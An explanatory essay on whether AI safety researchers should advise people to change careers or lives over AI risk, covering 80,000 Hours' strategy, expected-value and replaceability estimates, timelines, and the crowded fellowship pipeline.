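# Whether AI safety researchers should advise people to change their careers or daily lives because of AI risk

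## What AI risk advocates ask of individuals

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Many of the people who warn about it also give personal advice about jobs, money, family, purchases or political activity. Some of them are AI safety researchers, who do technical or policy research to understand or reduce AI risk, inside or outside AI companies. Even people who agree about the danger disagree about whether these researchers should give such advice.

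Suppose a 34-year-old software engineer at a bank becomes convinced that AI risk is serious and asks a safety researcher what to do. She has a mortgage, a small child, and no particular knowledge of machine learning. The researcher might advise her to retrain and apply for research jobs, stay at the bank and donate part of her salary, cancel her chatbot subscription, or leave her working life unchanged and write to her legislator. Each answer depends on guesses about how near the danger is and how much one person can change.

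Many people now ask what they should do about AI risk. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later, in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views and complained that Coxon had named no project to shut down and no law to pass. One of Forlini's friends, an arts reporter in local news, had already asked in a group chat what to do about the impending apocalypse.

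Experts disagree about the size and timing of the risk. Forlini reported that Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replying to Coxon's post, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (Todd) lists other estimates. The median AI researcher in a 2023 poll put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at over 5%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10–20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures differ partly because they don't all estimate the same event over the same period. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, rejects the premise and calls extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed.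 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, thinks AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work is likely by 2040 and may come much sooner. People in the field call such an estimate a timeline.

Personal advice about AI risk covers careers, private life, purchases and politics. The career advice is to take jobs that reduce the risk, fund such work from a well-paid job, or refuse jobs that speed up AI development. The advice on private life is about saving, children and study, in case the next few decades are unlike the last few. The advice on purchases is to stop paying for AI companies' products. The political advice is to speak up, lobby representatives and join campaigns.

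### How 80,000 Hours came to concentrate on AI

Career advice has the longest record of the four, mostly because of 80,000 Hours, which Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded in 2011. Its name is the approximate number of hours in a working life. The organisation developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and explicit estimates to try to find and do what helps others most.

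80,000 Hours first focused on global health. Todd traces this to data ranking health treatments by how much ill health they prevented per dollar. The best were about 10 times as cost-effective as the mean and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Todd notes that the original analysis overstated the very top result, but the best treatments stayed at the top after correction. Some charities could save a child's life for about $3,000, while government agencies in rich countries would spend over $1 million to save one. Many of the staff began giving away at least 10% of their incomes. The same arithmetic supports earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. At $3,000 a life, a banker who gives $60,000 a year saves about twenty people a year, quite possibly more than she would by working for the charity herself. In its early years, the press knew 80,000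 Hours largely for this idea.

The staff kept looking for larger problems that fewer people were working on. This led them to factory farming, pandemics and, in 2016, AI. A neural network had just mastered the board game Go much sooner than people expected, and the staff reasoned that machines smarter than humans would matter as much as the arrival of a new intelligent species. AI has topped their list of problems ever since, according to 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, but the effort they put into it varied. In 2024, only about 12 of the 38 episodes on their main podcast feed dealt with AI.

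In 2025, 80,000 Hours brought its work into line with its problem ranking by announcing that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn the wide range of tasks humans can. The staff, who described the decision as "taking a bet", thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have said five years earlier. Governments had not yet fixed the laws and norms around AI, so people who started soon could still influence them. Few people were doing the work, and 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on alignment and control even now at probably around 1,000. The organisation would do little or no new research into careers in other fields and would set a higher bar for listing jobs outside AI on its job board.

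Many users disliked the plan when 80,000 Hours opened it to comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. An organiser of the student group at the University of Chicago said the group ended its introductory course by sending students to 80,000 Hours for one-to-one advice, which organisers had presented as useful for every sort of altruistic career. They had already begun to feel uncomfortable about that description, and now they would probably have to send students elsewhere. Another commenter said that referring newcomers to a service that steered everyone towards AI felt like "a bit of a bait and switch".

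Others doubted that a central organisation should commit entirely to one cause when the ranking of causes is so uncertain. One of them, who worked on AI full time, cited a survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have become involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause. Several people wanted the AI programme to go ahead under a new name, with the old name kept for broad advice.

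A commenter who had managed the French translation of the career guide raised the objection that seems hardest to answer, because the commenter shared the goal. They had found 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good at work, and would have skipped a website about AI. They gradually came to see existential risk (the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster) as a top priority, and the largest share of their donations in the previous year had gone to AI.

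The psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized 80,000 Hours from the opposite direction. He saw no credible path to safe AGI, and wanted the organization to campaign to shut down efforts to build it instead of sending more young people into AI companies.

The staff's main reply to the first group was that honesty mattered, since they believed AI was the most urgent problem in the world and their website did not convey this. Some users agreed that an adviser with strong views should declare them. The chief executive apologised for the tone of the announcement, conceded that the decision might be wrong, and said that the organisation existed to help solve the most pressing problems, not to recruit for effective altruism. The career guide and older articles would stay online, and people with other priorities could turn to services such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. The staff had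 considered a separate AI website but thought a new organisation would take too much time. They told Miller that they were less pessimistic about AGI going well and more pessimistic about getting the whole world to stop.

Honesty is a good answer to the charge of bait and switch, but it does not address the French translator's point. One staff member admitted that the organisation would "definitely" lose some newcomers. The traffic figures do not show how many. Visits to the website fell in late 2025, but 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* attributes this mainly to a cut in the organisation's own marketing.

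The timeline behind the decision has since lengthened. Part of the original evidence was a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. A commenter pointed out that an AI could meet the question's conditions by passing a few benchmarks, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a human, and the staff agreed that this was a mediocre proxy for AGI. 80,000 Hours replaced "AGI by 2030" with "AGI within the next decade" after January 2026. It now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% probability. A few extra years weaken the case for dropping everything at once more than the case for concentrating on AI, because ten years is still short compared with a forty-year career.

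### The advice in late 2026

The current menu is broader than "become a researcher". In 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, which the staff last revised in September 2026, they list nine paths centred on AI:

- technical safety research
- governance and policy
- security
- hardware
- advocacy
- grantmaking
- "fieldbuilding", or bringing other people into the field
- work related to China
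- "macrostrategy", research on the largest questions about how the transition should go

80,000 Hours still lists earning to give among its "other top paths", alongside journalism, pandemic prevention and US electoral politics. It also considers more dangers than it used to. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) ranks AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize control, near the top.

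They do not tell everyone to work on AI. Todd would rather someone take an excellent opportunity on a second-rank problem than a mediocre one on a top-ranked problem. He also thinks people with a developed skill should usually look for a way to apply it, so a great economist should not retrain as a biologist. By that reasoning, the engineer at the bank should look into AI security before she considers a doctorate. 80,000 Hours aims its advice at English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are unusually able and open to its way of thinking.

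Newer advice for everybody else requires neither a new career nor much time. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for 80,000 Hours on November 25, Wiblin (2026) addresses the fact that most people cannot switch to full-time work on the problem. Wiblin argues that most Americans, Europeans and Australians already believe AI development is moving at a dangerous speed, but do not yet treat it as one of their most important concerns. Wiblin also argues that politicians fear blame for a disaster they could have prevented, and that the US government could stop the race if it made the matter its top priority, since only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and the necessary chips come from a handful of factories. Wiblin therefore asks readers to tell friends and colleagues what they think, to say it repeatedly on social media, and to write to, call and visit their representatives.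 PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, gives a similar list in *Take action*, which includes asking one's employer to take an institutional position.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who argue about any of this advice are usually debating several questions at once, and the answers can differ. They may disagree about whether the action is good for the person who takes it, whether it reduces AI risk, or whether a safety researcher should be the one to recommend it.

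One participant in the 2025 discussion expected to be a decent enough safety researcher and thought the work was a good idea in general, but decided against it because they were "pretty sure it would totally fry my nerves". Taking the job might have reduced the risk but been bad for the participant. Someone who expects advanced AI soon might be happier spending money now than saving it for retirement, but this would not change the danger to the world.

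Even if a change of job would suit the engineer and also help, the researcher may be the wrong person to urge it. Knowing how neural networks fail doesn't qualify someone to advise on household finance or the job market, and a researcher's employer, if it is an AI company, may gain if the engineer applies. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) makes a related criticism of the movement that produced much of the career advice. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026), writing from inside the industry, objects to people who called for extreme actions in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. But giving no advice also has a drawback. As Forlini complained, a warning without a suggestion is more likely to produce anxiety than change.

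Advisers judge whether an action reduces the risk partly by calculation, using ideas from decision theory and economics. One is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose $9,000 would save three children if given to a health charity, while the same sum would fund a research project with a 10% chance of saving 50 people and a 90% chance of saving nobody. The project's expected value is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0 = 5 lives, which is more than the charity's three, although the project will most likely save nobody. Cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of the world's 8 billion people in expectation, a figure Todd uses. Critics worry that this reasoning lets a tiny probability of a vast benefit justify almost anything, and 80,000 Hours says it does not take such calculations literally.

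Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an engineer gets a job at a safety organisation and fixes 100 security flaws in her first year. If the runner-up for the post would have fixed 90, her counterfactual impact is 10 flaws. If the organisation would have left the post empty, her impact is all 100. Economists and effective altruists use the term "replaceability" for the degree to which someone else would have done the same work. Replaceability is hard to observe because the employer never finds out what the runner-up would have done.

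## How effective altruists estimate the value of an AI safety career

To apply these ideas, effective altruists first choose a problem, then choose a role within it, and then ask how much of the good would have happened without them. If most of it would have, earning to give may be the better plan. The engineer at the bank could work through these steps in an evening with a spreadsheet, and several people have posted theirs online. Their answers differ by factors of thousands, mainly because the calculation depends on some numbers that nobody has measured.

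### Choosing a problem

Effective altruists usually compare problems by their scale (how much harm they do), neglectedness (how few people already work on them) and tractability (how much progress more work would bring). 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* begins with scale because people judge it badly by instinct. When a BBC journalist urged Britons to unplug idle phone chargers, the physicist David MacKay measured a few and estimated that doing so would save at most 0.01% of the country's energy. Home insulation would save nearly a thousand times as much.

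Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. The charity Malaria Consortium sends medicine first to the places with the most malaria and the least medicine, so each additional million dollars saves fewer lives. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the last. Going from 100 workers to 200 would then do about as much good as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

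80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives each factor a number so that the factors can be multiplied. It defines solvability as the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, which introduced that definition in 2017, suggests 10–100% for a problem where progress is easy and 1% for one where progress is slow.

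Suppose 1,000 people work full time on a problem, solving it would lower the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, and another 1,000 people would solve a tenth of it. Together, the newcomers would lower the risk by one percentage point, or about 0.001 points each. 80,000 Hours' scoring table gives the same figure for such a problem. Its staff describe these absolute figures as extremely approximate and prefer to use the scores to compare problems.

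Even the comparisons depend on how broadly the analyst defines each problem. Malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole, because it is one of the most promising parts of global health. It is also unclear who counts as working on AI risk, since engineers whose commercial work is making chatbots follow instructions may also be reducing the danger. Under 80,000 Hours' rules, the analyst would leave these engineers out of the headcount and instead lower the solvability score, assuming that companies have already tried many of the promising approaches.

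### Choosing a role

80,000 Hours compares jobs working on the same problem mainly by four factors. Role impact is the good a person does through the work itself, advocacy and donations. Career capital is whatever puts the person in a better position later, such as skills, contacts and reputation. Personal fit is the person's chance of excelling, and supportive conditions cover job satisfaction and how the job affects the rest of the person's life. *Career framework* summarises the standard version, which adds the other three factors together and multiplies the sum by personal fit.

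Personal fit strongly affects the total because it multiplies the sum of the other three factors. If the engineer gives a research job 10 on those factors but rates her fit at 0.3, the total is 3. A security job with a score of 8 and a fit of 0.9 totals 7.2. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, and that someone who finds the work totally demotivating will have almost no impact.

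She also needs to know what would happen if she turned the job down. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagined a graduate, Sophie, with two offers. She can work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world at $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and give away two thirds of it. MacAskill argued that she would do far more good by donating, for four reasons:

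- Her $100,000 pays for a doctor in her place and for another one besides.
- She can send the money to the very best programmes, while an employee has to go where there is a vacancy.
- If she changes her mind about the best cause over the next 30 years, she can redirect a donation more easily than a career.
- The runner-up for the charity job would do nearly as much good there as she would, but whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably donate very little.

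MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate would make 40 times as much difference by donating as by taking a charity job. He assumed that the donations would pay for two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective, and that half the good done in the charity job would have happened anyway (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5).

These numbers suit AI safety less well. Most of the advantage comes from the factor of ten, which assumes that the charity worker would have ended up at a mediocre charity. Someone who has used the framework above to choose a problem, and has an offer from an organisation she thinks is among the best, should replace the ten with a one, which reduces the advantage to 4. If her donations would pay for only half a worker, the advantage falls to 1, meaning the two careers are equally valuable.

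80,000 Hours relied heavily on the replaceability argument in its early talks but later backed away from it. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it conceded that nobody knows how much to subtract for what a replacement would have done. An employer who loses its first choice may hire nobody, or may find that the second choice is much worse. The runner-up is also free to do good somewhere else. Todd had already raised a version of this last point in a master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), which pointed out that one replacement sets off a chain of others, so comparing only the first two candidates gives the wrong answer.

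Suppose the engineer takes a safety job and the runner-up goes to a second safety organisation. If the number of posts is fixed, he displaces a third person, who leaves the field, and the field has swapped its weakest member for the engineer. If the second organisation creates a post for him, the field has grown by one. The engineer can't tell which has happened, although she can ask the employer what it would do without her, as 80,000 Hours suggests.

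80,000 Hours apologised for presenting replaceability too simply, which had probably put some readers off good jobs at effective organisations. It also withdrew the idea that replaceability excuses taking a harmful job. It still thought that someone who gives away 30% or more of their income is nearly irreplaceable as a donor, because so few people do this. But it now gave better reasons for earning to give. Some people are unusually good at making money, donors can move money to whatever is most urgent, researchers have studied which uses of money work best, and well-paid jobs often build career capital.

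Suppose the engineer could donate $60,000 a year if she stayed at the bank, and a safety organisation spends perhaps $200,000 a year on each researcher. Her donation would pay for 30% of a researcher's work. If she would be as productive as the researcher she would help fund, and the job would otherwise stay unfilled, she would do over three times as much good by taking it. She would do more good by staying at the bank and donating if she would be only a fifth as productive as that researcher, or if a runner-up for the job would have done 90% of her work.

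Money only helps if the organisation can find someone to hire. In a summary of a May 2026 interview with Todd, Qureshi gives METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, as an example of a good place to donate. METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter, which is a reason to apply for a job there as well as to donate.

### What one more worker is worth

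Under logarithmic returns, if each doubling of the field cuts the risk of catastrophe by *d*, then growing from *N* workers to *N* + 1 cuts it by *d* × log₂(1 + 1/*N*). For a large field this is very nearly

cut in risk from one more worker ≈ *d* / (*N* ln 2)

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. The division by 0.69 is there because early recruits in a doubling add more than late ones. The next person to join adds about 1.44 times the average for that doubling, and the last adds about 0.72 times.

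If *d* is one percentage point and the field has about 1,100 people, one more worker cuts the risk by 1 ÷ (1,100 × 0.69), or about 0.0013 percentage points. With 8 billion people now alive, that is about 105,000 lives saved in expectation. The engineer would have to donate over $300 million to health charities to save as many lives, at $3,000 each.

Nobody has measured *d*, and the result moves in proportion to it:

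| Cut in risk per doubling (percentage points) | Workers in the field | Cut per extra worker (percentage points) | Expected lives saved, of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 0.0013 | 105,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 0.00013 | 10,500 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.00014 | 11,500 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.0000014 | 115 |
| −0.5 (the work does harm) | 1,100 | −0.00066 | −52,000 |

The right value for *N* is also unclear. 80,000 Hours notes that for a problem with a one-off solution, such as inventing a vaccine, the relevant quantity is all the work ever done on it, not this year's workforce. Much alignment research is like this. If the field's total is 15,000 years of work and the engineer adds five, she cuts the risk by about 0.0005 points instead of 0.0013.

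*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses the same model but measures the benefit in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. If 350 people work in the field, and growing it from nothing to 100,000 people would cut the risk by a total of 20 percentage points, then one more career averts 49 microdooms. That 20-point reduction corresponds to a *d* of 1.2 percentage points in the formula above. If 1,100 people work in the field, one more career averts about 16 microdooms.

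In a second version of the microdoom model, 10% of the people produce 90% of the impact. If the average person averts 49 microdooms, someone in the top tenth averts about 440 and everyone else about 5. Someone who doesn't know which group she will fall into can reasonably use the average, but after a year or two of work she will have a better idea and may find that the case for staying has become much weaker.

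*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (April 2026) gives the widest range of estimates. In its low case, 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, which works out to 830 years of human life per researcher. In its median case, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%, which works out to 5 million years each, about 6,000 times as much. Both cases divide the total benefit by the number of researchers, which gives the average contribution rather than what one more person would add. If returns are logarithmic starting from a single worker, the average contribution in a field of 1,100 is about seven times the next person's.

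### The $5 million estimate

In spring 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, who was choosing between AI safety and entrepreneurship with earning to give, published a fuller calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum. The student tried to make each assumption modest, so that the answer would be a minimum:

- a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe
- a 5% relative cut in that risk for each doubling of research, which makes *d* only 0.0375 percentage points
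- a career of 3.6 years, from graduation in 2029 to the arrival of AGI in about 2033
- 1.7 years' worth of average research in that time, since beginners produce less, out of a total of about 15,000 for the field
- a 30% share of the work that nobody else would have done
- 90 billion people at stake, most of them not yet born

The headline result was that a person would have to donate about $5 million every year until AGI to do as much good as the career. The donations would go to charities that GiveWell, a nonprofit charity evaluator, recommends for saving lives cheaply. The career as a whole was valued at $13.6 million, but matching it would take about $18.4 million in donations at mid-career, because the student discounted donations for the possibility that AGI arrives soon. A friendly AGI might have saved a child whom a donation saved, and in a catastrophe that child would die a few years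 later.

Applying the formula above to the listed inputs gives about 1,700 lives, or $6.6 million at the student's $4,000 a life. That is half the published total, so the spreadsheet must include something the list leaves out.

More seriously, one input was wrong. The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. A member of the group wrote in to say that its estimate, from 2022, was 25%, and that the January 2026 AGI forecast the student had cited did not exist. The student added a correction on May 18, could not say where the 0.75% had come from, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The Samotsvety member thought the remaining inputs looked about right. But the result is proportional to the risk, so using 25% would multiply the annual figure by 33, to about $170 million. Since the result can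 change this much and still look plausible to readers, the calculation does little to narrow the range of values they might believe.

The result depends almost as much on whom the student counts. The 90 billion people on the AI side include future generations, but the donation side counts only the child the donor saves. If the student had counted only the 8 billion people alive now, the $5 million would have been about $450,000 a year, which a few people who earn to give do donate.

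Commenters also doubted that GiveWell was the right comparison. Someone who already accepts the argument about AI risk would presumably donate to AI safety, and one commenter estimated that far less than $1 million a year spent there would match the $5 million. The student had chosen GiveWell to persuade friends who trusted global health charities but not claims about AI. The comparison may help persuade them, but someone deciding between a safety job and funding safety work should compare those two directly, as in the engineer's example.

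### When to do the work

The value of a year of work also depends on when it happens relative to advances in AI, which the estimates so far have ignored. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded on May 7, 2026, Todd described three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows around 2030, or even in 2028. In the second, bottlenecks such as slower growth in computing power delay that automation until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop yielding improvements, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

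Some people argue that everyone should plan for the fastest scenario. The world would be least prepared for it and few people would be working on it, so each person's work would matter more. If it doesn't happen, they can usually change their plans later. Todd also gave the opposing case. A student who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029 and can do little in that scenario, but after ten years of working up through government, they might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. A senior official is already in a position to help and would gain much less by waiting. Todd therefore thinks younger people should generally aim at somewhat longer timelines, while established people can concentrate on the short ones.

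The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, another podcast from May 2026, reports that Todd asks when a person's own impact will peak instead of when AGI will arrive. Todd puts the best year where the person's rising ability crosses the falling leverage of the work. More precisely, impact is ability multiplied by leverage, so it peaks when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than leverage is shrinking. If leverage falls by 20% a year, a student whose ability grows by 50% a year should keep preparing, because each year of delay raises the impact she could have by 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). An official whose ability grows by only 5% a year should act now, because waiting a year would reduce his impact by 16% (1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84).

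Another university student compared two paths in a numerical example on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Sprinting into technical safety research was worth 5 units of impact if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium. Staying at university to build foundations, and perhaps help build the field, was worth nothing if timelines are short and 50 if they are medium. If the two timelines are equally likely, sprinting has an expected value of 3.5 and staying has an expected value of 25. Sprinting has the higher expected value only if the probability of a short timeline, *p*, satisfies 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 50(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above about 91%.

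The student admitted that the numbers were made up, and the result depends almost entirely on the 50. If the slow path is worth 10 in the medium case, the threshold drops to 62%. Someone who trusts the forecasters who expect the fastest progress could easily be that confident.

The value of a career path also depends on how long it takes to become useful. An essay on policy careers from the summer of 2026 argues that it can take about a year, because many AI policy questions are so new that nobody has much of a head start. It compares the coming period to the start of the pandemic in March 2020, when the people who mattered were often those who were well placed and reacted fast, and argues that a six-year PhD makes little sense if the next one to four years are decisive. If the essay is right, the slow path's advantage is much smaller than tenfold. A year may well be enough to become useful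 on a narrow policy question, but nobody reaches a senior government post that quickly.

Todd's own advice in 2026 is nearer to the sprint than his remarks on students suggest. Qureshi sets out his plan for moving into the field within months:

- read the essential material and take a short course
- decide between operations, communications or policy, and technical research
- ask people at the target organisations what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate
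- apply widely
- produce one piece of work that an employer can look at

Organisations that 80,000 Hours has surveyed often say they lack operations staff, meaning people who can manage, hire and keep accounts. The engineer's experience of running a team at the bank might be more valuable to them than her programming skills.

Todd also tells people not to rule out AI work just because it doesn't interest them yet. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of Jess Whittlestone, a philosophy student at Oxford who moved into evidence-based policy, then into AI ethics, and came to lead AI policy at a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Whittlestone now finds the subject fascinating. But this is only one example, and Todd was looking for successes when he picked it. A reader of the LessWrong post who works with analytical people at various career stages had seen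 the opposite pattern, in which the people who achieved most had felt drawn to their exact specialism from the start.

### Where the calculation is weakest

The inputs are the weakest part of these estimates, especially tractability. The Pennsylvania student took the 5% from a Forum comment that suggested 5–10% per doubling. This appears to be a comment on an earlier calculation, from 2022. Its writer was explaining how to handle diminishing returns and asked what would follow *if* a doubling were worth 5–10%. If this is the source, a hypothetical figure became the default in a calculator that people may use to choose careers.

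The usual reply is that the true figures don't need to be known if a career still looks excellent on pessimistic assumptions. This reasoning is sound when every input is a minimum. But the minimum for tractability is zero or less, and if tractability is zero, the estimated value of the career is also zero, however many people are at stake. The reply works better against people who accept that safety research does some good and doubt only that the risk is large.

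Another worry is that the probabilities are tiny. A cut in risk of 0.0013 percentage points gives the engineer about a 1-in-76,000 chance of changing the outcome, and some people think it is unreasonable to reorganise a life around such odds.

The economist Charles Jones estimates the value of reducing AI risk without counting future generations. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he starts from the $10 million that US regulators generally use as the value of a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of one death is worth $100,000, which is more than US annual output per person. Avoiding a 1% risk to everyone would therefore justify very large spending.

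This is a reply to people who think a 1% risk is too small for society to bother with, but it doesn't show how much one worker can reduce that risk. By the same arithmetic, a single hire who cut the risk by 0.0013 percentage points would be worth $131 to each American, or about $45 billion to the whole country. Society may neglect the problem badly enough for one hire to be worth that much, but it seems at least as likely that *d* is much less than one percentage point.

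*How much does work in AI safety help the world* offers a rougher check. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future, so each person's equal share of that influence is about one part in 10 billion. If the chance that a safety career makes the difference is much smaller than that, the person could probably use their share better elsewhere. The engineer's chance of 1 in 76,000 is about 130,000 times larger, so that career passes. The test can rule out hopeless plans, but it is too lenient to help anyone choose between decent ones.

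*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, written by someone who had spent two years working only on AI safety, raises a more fundamental objection, which philosophers call cluelessness. Nobody can foresee the long-run effects of preventing extinction. Humans might build a wonderful civilisation or spread factory farming to other planets. People already slaughter about 100 billion animals a year, and on a moral view that counts only suffering, a larger human future could be a disaster. Even short-run effects are hard to predict. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI millions of dollars early on, which may have increased the risk.

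The essay recommends spreading effort across causes and moral views by earning to give, doing work that helps several causes at once, or specialising as part of a varied community. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow from cluelessness. Someone who thinks safety work is slightly more likely to do good than harm has a reason to support it among other things, but someone who has no idea either way has no more reason to support it than to oppose it, and spreading money around doesn't help. The writer admitted to feeling clueless in the second sense and fell back on causes with short chains of effects, such as caring for one's family, but then conceded that even helping a child who has fallen off a skateboard could have terrible consequences decades later.

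The cluelessness objection, that nobody can predict the long-term effects of an action, applies equally to helping a child, so it is not a reason to prefer a job at a bank to one in AI safety. It does weaken estimates that get most of their value from billions of future people, whose lives nobody can predict. It has much less force against the claim that an AI catastrophe would kill the 8 billion people alive now, because that harm is close and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. Someone persuaded by the objection could reasonably leave future generations out of the estimate and keep the rest.

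The most practical objection is that safety work may have made things worse. One commenter on the Pennsylvania estimate believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Others worry that the field gives decision-makers a false sense of security, or that talk of AI's dangers helped inspire the founding of the companies now competing to build it. 80,000 Hours cites Scared Straight, a well-meant American programme that showed young offenders life in prison. Multiple studies found that it probably increased crime, and a Washington state institute put the social harm at more than $200 for each dollar spent. Researchers could discover this by comparing participants with similar young people, but they have no similar world without AI safety research to compare with ours.

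To account for this, the student proposed assuming a 90% chance that doubling the field cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which gives an expected cut of 8%. A commenter pointed to a much more pessimistic model by the research group Rethink Priorities. By default, it assigns a small alignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. If the good and bad effects were equally large, the expected benefit would be 1.4% of the benefit from certain success.

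High stakes are no defence here, because they multiply the harm as well as the good. A better defence is that some jobs can do good even if others do harm. The commenter who thought past research had backfired would have preferred more theoretical work that doesn't directly help companies sell products. They also cared less about the model than about whether a newcomer could explain how earlier safety work had done harm and how she would avoid repeating it. Most newcomers couldn't do that on their first day. The engineer could at least ask each prospective employer whether her work would also help someone release a more powerful AI model sooner.

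## The chance that a career change succeeds, and who pays when it fails

These estimates all assume the engineer gets the job. Any one application will probably fail, because far more people want to work on AI risk than existing organisations can hire. If she leaves the bank to look for a job and finds nothing, she loses months of pay, and the causes she supports lose her donations.

### How crowded the field is

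The figure of about 1,100 people in the field, used in the earlier calculations, matches a count from September 2025. The compiler listed every organisation they could find and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. About 600 worked in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same person estimated a total of 400 for 2022. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would reach roughly 730 by late 2026. A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs found no reliable count for that year.

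The 2025 count has errors in both directions. It leaves out academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. It counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

Most newcomers to technical research start with a fellowship, a programme of a few months in which an experienced researcher supervises their project. The spring review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed a year earlier. Policy fellowships will add perhaps several hundred. These totals count some people more than once. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 11% of more than 600 alumni of nine advanced fellowships had gone on to do another fellowship.

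Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal Research, which runs one of them, says it accepts around 3% and similar programmes accept 1–5%. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR, a larger and less selective programme, reports that SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos expects to accept well over 500 of these applicants, or about one in twelve. Many of the extra applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose.

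MATS, probably the best-known fellowship, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 passed a first screening by a language model. After further scoring by a language model, 804 remained and applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 (5.7% of all applicants) received offers.

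At MATS, about 6.4% of the people who chose empirical research received an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for computing infrastructure, although applicants could choose several subjects. Infrastructure was harder to enter than the other two, though the engineer might expect such an unglamorous specialism to be easier.

Around 80% of the same 600 alumni were still working in AI safety, though the compiler calls this result preliminary. This figure doesn't show how much the fellowships helped, because strong applicants might have found jobs without them. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected.

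### Shortages in a crowded field

Employers complain of a shortage of people while rejecting hundreds of applicants. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and traced much of the problem to a lack of supervisors. There are few senior researchers, and each can guide only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision. They also prefer someone they or a trusted colleague has worked with, because a bad hire would do too much damage.

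AI tools seem to be making this worse for beginners. Interviewees told MATS that senior engineers get more out of coding agents because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. The engineer at the bank has the engineering judgement these employers want, but nobody in AI safety can vouch for her.

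Kairos concluded in 2026 that the largest gap had shifted from research to generalists, who do operations and fieldbuilding. The spring review found that heads of operations and chiefs of staff were especially scarce, and an organisation without one may be unable to grow. Information security is another gap. AI companies asked for it in nearly half of their posts on 80,000 Hours' job board.

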